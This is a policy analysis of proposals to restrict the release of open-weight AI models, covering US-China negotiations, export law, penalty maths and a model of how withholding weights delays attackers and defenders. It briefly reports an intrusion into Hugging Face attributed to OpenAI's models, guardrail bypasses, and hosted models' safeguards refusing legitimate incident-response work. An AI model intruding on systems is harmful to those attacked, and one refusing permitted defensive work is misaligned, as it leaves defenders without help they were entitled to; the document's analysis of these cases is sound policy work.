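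The agreement would ban publication of the most dangerous models altogether. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may become too capable to release openly in any safe form, which could leave most of the world without access to them.

### How the proposals differ

Loke and Casper want the United States and China to start with a technical working group, where experts from both countries would meet regularly to share concerns and good practice. The group could later agree on standards for high-risk open-weight models, and perhaps on red lines for closed ones. Loke and Casper think open-weight models suit an agreement between two states that distrust each other, because anyone can download a published model and check whether it meets the standards.

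That kind of check comes too late to prevent a release. To test a model beforehand, each government would need access to the other's unpublished models, which takes more trust. Staged access makes this easier, because foreign testers can use a hosted model before the developer releases its weights.

Özcan and colleagues would give more responsibility to AI safety institutes (government bodies, such as AISI, that test advanced models). The institutes would set risk thresholds and testing methods. They could also use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system meets a standard. One difficulty is that the institutes have different priorities. Singapore's, for instance, seems more interested in particular uses of AI than in frontier models.

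Common standards would still be an improvement. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical or biological weapons. Around the same time, DeepSeek published an update to R1 that beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. That result doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous, but the companies had no shared test that could have shown whether it was.

Chinese scholars have proposed rules that Beijing could introduce on its own. Cheung and Wang describe a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Under Chen's proposal, developers of basic open-source technology would only have to register it with regulators. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology central to national security would normally stay private.

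Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone find vulnerabilities in computer systems or work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons. Read literally, the rule on vulnerabilities would cover almost every strong programming model, and would have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3 and Zhipu from publishing GLM-5.3.

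Chen's scheme is more flexible, but it is designed to protect China's national security. A model that mainly threatened other countries' networks might pass, so members of an international agreement would also need to count harm abroad. Cheung and Wang found that support for tiers was growing, but that no law had adopted them by August.

Amodei's proposal for compulsory tests is the broadest, because it applies to all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A month earlier, he had called for regulation to block the unsafe deployment of powerful models, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The United States has only voluntary evaluations of high-risk models before deployment, which an executive order set up on 2 June 2026 and which apparently leave out open-weight models.

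| Proposal | What it would keep private | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Loke and Casper | Nothing at first, though shared standards and red lines might follow | The United States and China |
| Özcan and colleagues | Models without good evidence that developers can control the risks | Developers in states that adopt the standards |
| Chen Bing | Technology central to national security, with narrow exceptions | Chinese developers |
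| Huang Li | Models that could help make biological or chemical weapons, or find software vulnerabilities | Chinese developers |
| Amodei | Models that tests show to be too dangerous | Developers of all sufficiently capable models, eventually worldwide |

These proposals could be combined. A working group could develop the tests, and each government could then enforce the results through its own law. China would not have to copy American regulation, as long as both countries blocked the release of the same kinds of models.

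### The temptation to publish

A release is much easier to detect than secret training, because the file has to be public for people to use it. Proving that the release breaks the agreement takes longer, because somebody has to test the model. The joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's K3 appeared a week after its launch. If Moonshot had published the weights on launch day, people around the world would have had copies before the assessment came out.

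A government might also claim that one of its companies had suffered a leak, which is another reason to combine a release ban with a duty to protect weights.

A developer can gain when its rivals' models become unavailable, as happened in June 2026. The day after the American government cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Z.ai published GLM-5.2. According to an article in Lawfare, the company promised borderless access to a model that any business could run on its own hardware. Z.ai had presumably planned the release already, so the American order probably didn't cause it. But the order made the sales pitch more convincing, and an agreement that kept other models private would do the same for whoever broke it.

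Newcomers are also a problem. A pact between the United States and China would leave out France, whose leading developer, Mistral, reaffirmed its commitment to open weights in 2025. Özcan and colleagues report that Mistral presents this commitment as serving France's goal of AI sovereignty. As the calculations in the previous section showed, members can't make up for one developer state outside the agreement by being more careful themselves.

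Some newcomers depend on what the members publish. Two days after the American order, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. A city is very unlikely to train a frontier model from scratch. If members stopped publishing their strongest base models, such developers would fall further behind the frontier, though they could keep using the models they already have.

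The agreement should also survive its first breach, and separate rules for each capability would let members give up one restriction and keep the others. If a newcomer publishes a model that can build sophisticated exploits, the members have little reason to keep withholding models that are equally good at it, but they still have good reason to withhold a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

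Developers might also rush to publish before the rules took effect. The parties could reduce this risk by pausing releases above the threshold as soon as negotiations became serious, although they would have to agree on the threshold first.

### Punishing a release that nobody can reverse

A penalty is useful only if developers expect it before they publish. A company that cares only about money will hold back if:

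chance of punishment × size of penalty > gain from publishing

Suppose a company expects to gain $500 million by publishing a model while its rivals hold back. A penalty slightly above $500 million is enough to deter it if punishment is certain, but the penalty has to exceed $2.5 billion if the company sees only a one-in-five chance of punishment. Governments are nearly certain to detect a public release, so the uncertainty is mainly about whether they will punish the company.

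So far, Washington has been reluctant to use its heaviest penalties. One is the Entity List, a trade blacklist that makes it hard for foreign companies to buy American technology. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, from the newsletter China Tech Bite (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), reports that the United States had not used the list against Chinese open-weight developers by October, despite the accusations of distillation. Washington seemed to prefer narrower restrictions, alongside technical defences by American companies and support for American open-weight models.

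The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which would weaken a threat to cut them off. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Washington tightened the restrictions again just before the two presidents met in November. An offer to relax them might have more influence, because Washington could withdraw it after a breach.

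Chinese companies would also need more chips if they stopped publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the chip shortage makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve their users while training new models. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve those users, but under a release ban the developers would have to do it themselves. Selling them chips for this would compensate them, but they could use the same chips for training, and the sales would conflict with Amodei's demand to stop selling powerful chips to China.

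Domestic enforcement is probably the best deterrent. Each government could require a permit to publish models above the threshold and punish executives who published without one. Other members would then only have to make sure that each government enforced its own law. Webster thinks the Chinese government can certainly stop its companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. The government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness and control. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable.

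### American export law favours publication

The US government would find it harder to stop a release. American export rules treat published information leniently, because requiring a licence to send abroad what anyone can already read would achieve little. The January 2025 rule on AI model weights followed the same principle and exempted published weights. A company could therefore have avoided the rule by publishing its model's weights, even though publication makes a dangerous model hardest to control.

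Cheung and Wang report that nothing has replaced the rule since Washington withdrew it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* adds that the export category created for model weights still exists, but the Commerce Department isn't enforcing it. Chinese legal scholars have noticed that an upload to Hugging Face counts as publication under American law, and they see this as a way for Chinese models to spread worldwide without the United States being able to block them.

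The United States first applied export controls to an AI model, rather than to chips, in its June 2026 order against Anthropic. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter arrived without warning. According to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*, the ban on foreign nationals also covered Anthropic's own employees.

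An order aimed at foreigners also shut out Americans because Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. CEPA reports that the government later backed down in stages, starting with Mythos.

Lawyers doubt that the order had a sound basis. A foreign customer who uses a hosted model receives answers, while the weights stay on a server in the United States. According to another article in Lawfare, the export rules define "technology" broadly enough that some answers might count, such as information needed for a cyberattack, but it is far from clear that using a model remotely is an export at all.

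The order does not show that the US government could stop a developer from publishing weights. A similar letter might cover an American company's weights before it published them, since the exemption applies only to what is already public. That would be a new use of the power, and the company would probably challenge it. In most cases, such a letter would also be useless against a foreign developer.

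Free speech would be one ground for challenging a US restriction on release. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In 1999, another appeals court had ruled for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, finding that licensing the publication of encryption code was a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. The full court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case.

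Model weights are harder to defend as speech because they are billions of numbers that no person wrote and hardly anyone can read for ideas. The court in *Junger* also said that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. A ban that covered only models with a proven dangerous capability and provided for quick court review would be more likely to survive a free-speech challenge than a licence requirement for all weights.

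International export rules have a similar gap. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses, exempts software "in the public domain", meaning software made available without restrictions on passing it on. A model under the MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses for most of its weights, seems to fit that description.

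Changing the exemption would be slow because the members, which include Russia, decide by consensus. It also wouldn't solve the main problem, because China, whose companies publish the most capable open-weight models, isn't a member. However, members apply the shared lists through their own laws and can adopt stricter controls, so a few developer states could control publication without waiting for the others.

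China may be building its own legal basis for restricting release. AsiaOne reports that the export controls China proposed in October cover the overseas deployment of AI models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs. The American order did almost the reverse, targeting foreigners' use of hosted models. The Chinese rules could support a release ban if officials treated the publication of weights as overseas deployment. Otherwise, companies could still give foreigners the whole model.

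### A suppliers' group for model weights

Small groups of states have restricted dangerous technology before. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime each began with seven states and now have 48 and 35 members, respectively. Their members agree on common guidelines rather than a treaty, and apply them through national export laws.

The missile regime uses tiers much like those proposed for AI. Its strictest rules cover complete missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members are expected to refuse nearly all exports of these, but they judge less sensitive items case by case. AI developer states could adopt the same arrangement, starting with a few members and adding other states as they approach the threshold.

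A single violation would do more damage to an agreement restricting the release of weights than to a supplier group that controls missile or centrifuge exports. A state that sells a missile or a centrifuge supplies one customer, which may still need spare parts, fuel and expert help. Other suppliers can refuse to provide these, and inspectors can look for the equipment, so the group can survive several prohibited sales. If a state lets a company publish weights, everyone can get them at once, and users need nothing more from the supplier.

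R Street argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, since officials track goods by serial number and inspect where they end up. Such controls suit chips much better than files. This is a strong argument against relying on export controls after a model's weights are published, but a weaker one against restricting publication itself, because until a developer posts the weights, the government can still act against a known company with staff and offices on its territory.

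### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Open-weight models were reportedly on the agenda early in the talks. Loke and Casper cite American media reports that three AI topics were planned for the presidents' Beijing summit in the first half of 2026: the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups, unexpected behaviour by AI systems, and autonomous weapons.

The September summit between Trump and Xi produced a regular dialogue on AI, which the two governments agreed to call "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House's summary of the results, as described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), lists no limit on open-weight release. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

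In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the most relevant result so far, because two governments can't enforce a common threshold unless they measure capabilities the same way. But sharing a method doesn't oblige either government to act on the test results.

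Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance also mentions an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. No reported outcome of the meeting restricts open weights. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

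Chinese companies have meanwhile acted before their government. Besides DeepSeek's policy, 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have said they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to make open release safer, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. Negotiators could build on these measures, but each company chooses its own limit and can change it whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model.

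## Whom does withholding weights delay?

The strongest objection to keeping weights private is that it delays defenders more than the most capable attackers. A foreign intelligence service that can't download a model may steal it, distil it or train its own, while a hospital's IT department can only wait. An agreement against release could therefore leave defenders further behind the attackers who threaten them most. But it would also delay attackers with little skill or money, and it would delay them the longest.

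### Three groups waiting for a substitute

Commey turns the objection into a mathematical model. A developer has an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence, and must decide how to release it. Three groups want the capability:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can put effort into finding a substitute, meaning another model that is good enough for the same job.
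- Opportunistic attackers use whatever is cheap and easy to get.
- Distributed defenders are the many software maintainers and organisations that protect their own systems.

The developer has four options: control access by hosting the model, give the model to chosen defenders first and publish the weights later (a defender-first window), publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them immediately with hardly any.

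If the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a constant yearly rate, as in the earlier calculation for the routes of escape. Their waiting times are therefore exponential:

chance of still having no substitute after t years = e^(−rate × t)

Each group's rate covers all its ways of getting a substitute, including theft, distillation, independent training and a rival's release. Commey sets the baseline rates at 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, as illustrations rather than estimates from data.

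The first result is that restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more access time than defenders exactly when they find substitutes at a higher rate. Access time is the number of years for which a group has the capability, with later years counting for less:

discounted access time = rate ÷ (r × (rate + r))

Here r is the yearly discount rate, which Commey sets at 0.35. Sophisticated adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90, out of a possible 2.86. Restriction therefore gives the adversaries an advantage of about two discounted months.

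### What release adds after one year

Releasing the weights gives everyone the capability at once, so it makes a difference only to those who would otherwise still be waiting for it. The table shows the share of the capability's value that release adds for each group after one year, assuming the model is equally useful to every group.

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait without release | Chance of having a substitute after a year | What release adds |
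|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0 | Very long | Close to 0% | Nearly 1 |

Defenders gain more than sophisticated adversaries because they were less likely to have found a substitute. Different substitution rates can reverse this. If defenders found substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, release would add 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders. Adversaries can also gain more, even if they find substitutes faster, when the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

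The gains don't show whether release is a good idea, because a unit of capability may do more harm in one group's hands than good in another's. If a unit does as much good with defenders as harm with sophisticated adversaries, release is ahead by 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11 between these two groups. But opportunists gain almost a full unit, so restriction is better if they do even a ninth as much harm per unit as sophisticated adversaries. This calculation leaves out the disadvantage of being unable to recall the weights.

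### The threshold for release

Commey also calculates how fast adversaries must find substitutes before release becomes better than controlled access. In a simplified version of the model, where harm is proportional to capability, there is at most one such threshold. It depends on how far the other effects of release make up for the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the capability from the start. Those effects are the benefits to defenders and legitimate users, minus opportunistic misuse and the cost of losing control of the weights. If they offset a share s of the harm, then:

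threshold rate = r × (1 − s) ÷ s

If s is one half, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so release is better when adversaries would wait less than 2.9 years on average for a substitute. If s is one fifth, release is better only when they would wait less than about nine months. If the other effects do more harm than good, controlled access is better no matter how quickly adversaries find substitutes.

In the full model, a large lead for attackers does disproportionately more damage than a small one. With the baseline numbers, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranks first, followed by safeguarded open weights, controlled access and minimally restricted weights. But Commey sets the penalty for being unable to recall safeguarded weights at 0.38, in arbitrary units. If it were above about 0.73, controlled access would rank above immediate safeguarded release. The model can't determine the size of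 this penalty, which may matter more than everything else in the model for a capability that could cause a catastrophe.

Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These figures depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32.3% of cases, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. With narrower ranges, it was best in only 7.7%. The model is more useful for identifying what to measure than for choosing a policy.

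### A head start for chosen defenders

A defender-first window works only if the chosen defenders finish protecting their systems before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders deploy protection at rate D, adversaries find substitutes at rate A, and the window lasts w years:

chance of a head start = D ÷ (D + A) × (1 − e^(−(D + A) × w))

Commey's baseline for D is 2.5 a year, so deployment takes about five months on average. The table uses this baseline and an adversary rate of 0.95.

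| Length of window | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|
| 11 days, Moonshot's delay before publishing K3 | 7% |
| 2 weeks, Z.ai's delay before publishing GLM-5.3 | 9% |
| 4 months | 50% |
| 1.72 years | 72% |

Extending the window further would hardly help, because adversaries would find a substitute first in the remaining 28% of cases.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) came closest to giving defenders a real head start. About 50 partners got access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, about five months before GLM-5.3 brought similar capabilities to everyone. Some organisations used their early access well. Mozilla, for instance, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

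Open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, were much slower. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to their maintainers by 2 November and knew of only 629 fixes, or 12%. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found only 217 fixes from Glasswing after seven months. Public records miss some fixes because maintainers sometimes release them without an announcement.

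At Commey's deployment rate, 71% of defenders would finish within six months. The 12% figure suggests that the baseline is too optimistic for open-source software, although it isn't directly comparable, since many of the reports were recent. If deployment took two years on average, defenders would have only a 34% chance of finishing first, even with an unlimited window.

Publishing the weights sooner would probably not have helped these maintainers much. They had too few people to check reports and write fixes, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. In three weeks, users of an Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with the closed model Claude Opus 4.7. This is evidence for giving many defenders access to a model, though these users did not need its weights.

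### How an agreement changes the waiting times

Commey's model covers a single developer's decision, and the possible substitutes include an AI model published by a rival. Opportunists can download that too, so the rate at which they obtain a substitute is close to zero only if nobody else releases a comparable model. An agreement among developer states would aim to prevent such releases.

Suppose rivals' releases contribute 0.60 a year to every group's rate, and other routes add 0.35 for sophisticated adversaries, 0.10 for defenders and nothing for opportunists. The totals for sophisticated adversaries (0.95) and defenders (0.70) then match Commey's baseline.

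| Group | Average wait if one developer withholds alone | Average wait if an agreement stops all releases |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 2.9 years |
| Distributed defenders | 1.4 years | 10 years |
| Opportunistic attackers | 1.7 years | Indefinite |

When a single developer withholds weights, opportunists wait only slightly longer than defenders. An agreement delays opportunists indefinitely, which is its main benefit, but it also widens the gap between sophisticated adversaries and defenders from about five months to about seven years. The objection to withholding therefore gets stronger as the agreement gets more effective, unless its members give defenders another way to use the capability.

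### When closed models refused to help

Hosted access, the obvious alternative, failed Hugging Face in July 2026, when the company was investigating the intrusion by OpenAI's models. Its security team wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and first tried closed models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face didn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

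The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. The log, which included stolen credentials, never left the company's systems. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders can't rely on tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that get defenders' accounts flagged during an attack (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026).

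Delangue's business depends on open models, but the incident is good evidence that safeguards can block legitimate defence when it is most needed. It is weaker evidence that developers should publish their most dangerous models. Hugging Face said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". GLM-5.2 was useful although it was well behind the frontier. The previous section suggested a fixed threshold based on whether a model can build the most powerful kind of Chrome exploit. That threshold would probably have allowed GLM-5.2's release, since the stronger Kimi K3 built no such exploits. A company with less hardware might also have struggled to run GLM-5.2.

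Developers can help such defenders without publishing weights. After the intrusion, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes three tiers of access that Anthropic introduced in October. The most basic tier is for defensive work such as responding to an intrusion. On one test, however, safeguards blocked 46 of 50 tasks in that tier, but none in the next tier, which is for authorised simulated attacks. The test doesn't show how the safeguards treat a log of somebody else's attack, so it's unclear whether the basic tier would have helped Hugging Face.

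Commey suggests either an emergency mode for identified responders, with logging and later review, or a vetted, unpublished model that a defender keeps on its own hardware. The second option protects the defender's data and works even if the provider is unavailable. But any defender with a copy could leak it, so this option suits a few operators of critical infrastructure better than thousands of small companies.

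Choosing who gets access is a problem for any such scheme. Anthropic planned to expand Glasswing together with the United States and allied governments. A hospital outside those countries might wait much longer for access than an American bank. States that want poorer countries to support a ban on release could promise those countries' defenders access on the same terms as their own.

### Does restriction push use out of sight?

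Gomes also objects that restricting access moves risky use to places where nobody can monitor it. Gomes expects that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, people will use AI through informal channels, countries without their own models will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and customers will move to providers outside Western regulation.

The evidence on whom withholding weights delays comes mostly from other kinds of restriction. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. American prosecutors also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or about 5,000 H100s at 2025 prices. Both cases confirm that people evade restrictions, but they don't show that a restriction on weights would increase total misuse,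 or that the chip controls failed to reduce the number of chips buyers obtained.

Gomes acknowledges that the monitoring cloud services allow doesn't cover models people run on their own computers. If a ban on release moved some of these people to hosted models, their activity would become more visible. Users are most likely to move to other suppliers when one country restricts its companies and another country's companies supply the same thing. An agreement that included both countries would leave users fewer alternatives, although models already released would remain available.

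Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but objects to imposing them without an alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. Requiring such an alternative is a sensible condition to attach to an agreement, and it would shorten defenders' long wait.

### Hacking and biology need different answers

In July, technology companies made a broader case for releasing weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with many signatories, argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that openness lets many teams find and fix flaws. It also says that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The letter concedes that nobody can control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace.

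The evidence on hacking is mixed. Earlier machine learning helped defenders by spotting unusual activity, but today's agents seem mainly to help attackers, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). Uren thinks open-weight models fill a real gap for defenders but expects them to give anyone serious hacking ability. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of 300 AI-discovered flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. That count leaves out flaws that attackers find with their own models and keep secret.

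The letter's argument is harder to defend for biology because, as Amodei warned, defence might take years longer than attack. His example in Anthropic's statement is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. A software company can send its users a fix overnight, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to administer it.

Publishing weights would also help ordinary defenders less in biology than in software. A small company can use a model to repair its own software, but a local clinic can't use one to develop and manufacture a vaccine. So few organisations can that a developer could vet each one. The tests that Amodei wants before release can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly a country could vaccinate its population.

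Suppose biological defences take three years to deploy on average. If one developer withholds a model for a year and sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year, the window formula gives defenders a 19% chance of finishing first. If an agreement cut the adversaries' rate to 0.35 and kept the weights private for five years, the chance would rise to 47%. The chance would be higher against groups that can't steal or train a model. A single developer can't provide a window that long, because a rival's release would end it.

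## Why do governments promote open-weight release, and can that change?

China and the United States, the two states whose restraint matters most, both encourage their companies to publish weights. China does so to make up for a chip shortage and gain influence abroad. The United States does so largely because it fears that everyone will come to depend on Chinese models. Many other governments want open weights because nobody can take them away. By early December 2026, China had proposed licences for open releases and the United States was considering disclosure rules for companies that use Chinese models, but neither had publicly blocked a release.

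### Why Beijing lets its companies publish

Chinese companies have far less money for chips than American ones. According to Cheung and Wang, America's four biggest technology firms invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while their Chinese equivalents invested less than $40 billion. Publishing weights partly makes up for the shortfall, because developers around the world then improve Chinese models at their own expense.

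Open-weight release also helps Chinese chipmakers. A chip runs a model quickly only if engineers have written software that fits the model's calculations to that chip, and Nvidia is far ahead in such software. A chipmaker that has the weights can run the model, find the slow steps and rewrite them. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that eight Chinese chipmakers had a new DeepSeek model working on their chips the day it came out in spring 2026. In July, the Chinese company Meituan published LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that it had trained on 50,000 Chinese processors. Huawei and other chipmakers immediately confirmed that their hardware could run it, according to *China's Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (China Economic Review, 2026). DeepSeek's founder estimates that four Huawei chips do the work of one Nvidia chip. At that ratio, Meituan's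 cluster was equivalent to about 12,500 Nvidia chips.

Abroad, Beijing presents open weights as a gift to poorer countries. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which aims to close the "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries. Cheung and Wang compare it to the development bank China set up a decade earlier, but with China mainly offering access to models instead of loans. Two days after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the state news agency Xinhua made the same case in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), which accuses Western companies of keeping the technology closed so that a few companies and nations can monopolise it.

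China also expects to gain influence abroad. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, writes that countries which adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them. A joint report by the House select committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe cheap technology exports as a way to create lasting dependence. These are scholars' views, but they fit an official instruction, also cited in the report, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

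Finally, Chinese officials want models that no foreigner can switch off. A ministry, bank or army unit that holds the weights can run a model offline on classified data.

In his July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping listed four principles for AI, with openness first and security second. Webster warns against reading the speech as an unconditional endorsement of open weights. The phrase Xi used about open source comes from a 2017 plan that predates today's language models, and he ended the speech by calling for better safeguards against loss of control.

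### Why Washington wants American open weights

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes open-weight models as useful to start-ups, researchers, and organisations whose data is too sensitive to send to a closed provider. It also calls them geostrategically valuable because they could become the standard in business and research worldwide, and the government wants those standards to reflect American values. The plan leaves the decision to publish with the developer.

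Policy since then has mostly followed that line. On 4 August 2026, the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing new models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the framework asks developers to submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, but exempts American open-weight models unless they later make a leap in capability. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the same exemption. The government had still not published the framework by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders could not tell exactly which models it covered or whether it let companies share models with foreign governments.

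The testing exemption for open-weight models covers the wrong models if the aim is to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, because a developer can still withdraw a closed model after a bad test result but can't recall weights it has released. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, because testing might delay the American open-weight models that the US government hopes will displace Chinese ones.

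Industry also pushed for openness. More than 270 companies and organisations signed the open letter that Microsoft published on 24 July, eight days after Moonshot launched K3. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Some signatories can profit when good weights are free because they sell chips (Nvidia, AMD and Intel), rent them out (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), or want cheap models for their own products (such as Uber and DoorDash).

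Anthropic did not sign, but OpenAI did, even though Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had reported that both were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI says it supports openness within a national framework, but it has not described that framework. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suspects that closed developers want safety rules that would keep competitors out. That suspicion makes it harder for Washington to restrict release even when there are good safety reasons to do so, because the companies with the most experience of dangerous models also have the most to gain from a restriction.

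### Why countries without frontier developers want weights

Europe's governments support open weights partly to reduce their dependence on American companies. In October 2025, the European Commission's Apply AI Strategy encouraged public bodies to buy European AI, with a focus on open source. The European Union's AI Act also excuses developers of open-source models from some paperwork. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of those models must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights. This is a firmer condition on release than any in American federal law, though the Act can't stop a company outside Europe from posting a model's weights online.

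The US government gave Europeans another reason to promote open-weight release in June 2026, when it cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models days after their release. According to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government acted after Amazon reported that researchers could bypass one model's guardrails. The safety concern may have been genuine, but any foreign hospital or bank that had built a service on those models lost access. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that US export policy is moving towards a system in which a country may need White House approval to train its own frontier models.

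For poorer countries, price matters as much as control. Sharma reports that Malaysian officials describe Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control". She compares their choice with Ethiopia's in 2006, when the Chinese company ZTE offered $1.5 billion of credit for a telephone network without asking Ethiopia to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia became so dependent on ZTE that it later had to split a contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

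A downloaded model creates less dependence than a telephone network because the supplier can't take it back. Sharma argues that a country still depends on the next release, which the supplier can withhold. So far, this dependence is weak. Southeast Asian developers have deliberately built regional models on both American and Chinese weights, and switching between them is still fairly easy.

A release ban would therefore look to many governments like rich states keeping the best technology for themselves. These governments would benefit from a ban too, because a pandemic started with the help of a downloaded model would also reach their countries. But they would lose access to models immediately, while the pandemic might never happen.

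### Who gives up more?

Equal limits on release would hurt China much more than the United States. The best open-weight models come from China, and the best American one is well behind them. If both countries stopped publishing their most capable models, China would lose much of its influence on the world's developers, and American companies would no longer face their cheapest competitors. Moonshot, for example, charges a third of what Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5, according to Xinhua. Beijing could reasonably suspect that a safety agreement was also a way to protect American sales.

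Some of China's benefits do not depend on publishing the most dangerous models, however. The table considers each in turn.

| Benefit of publishing | Could China get it while keeping its most dangerous models private? |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers can adapt their hardware to Chinese models | Yes, if developers give them the weights under contract |
| Ministries, banks and the army can run models offline | Yes, with private copies |
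| Foreign developers improve Chinese models without pay | Only for the weaker models that China still publishes |
| Poorer countries get cheap AI | Mostly, through weaker open models and hosted access to stronger ones |
| Foreign customers who distrust a Chinese service can run the model themselves | Only if the developer trusts them with a private copy |

The first two benefits should be the easiest to preserve. Chipmakers that support a new model on the day of its release have probably worked with the developer in advance anyway.

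Poorer countries could keep many benefits too. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes a language model for Southeast Asia and a system that finds defects in display panels, both built on Chinese open-weight models. Neither needs a model that can break into a web browser. Programming is the difficult case, because customers pay for coding skill, which developers can't easily separate from hacking skill.

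Hosted access is a weak substitute if one government can cut it off, as Washington did in June. A better offer would include providers in several countries and a promise that no single government could suspend service to a whole state.

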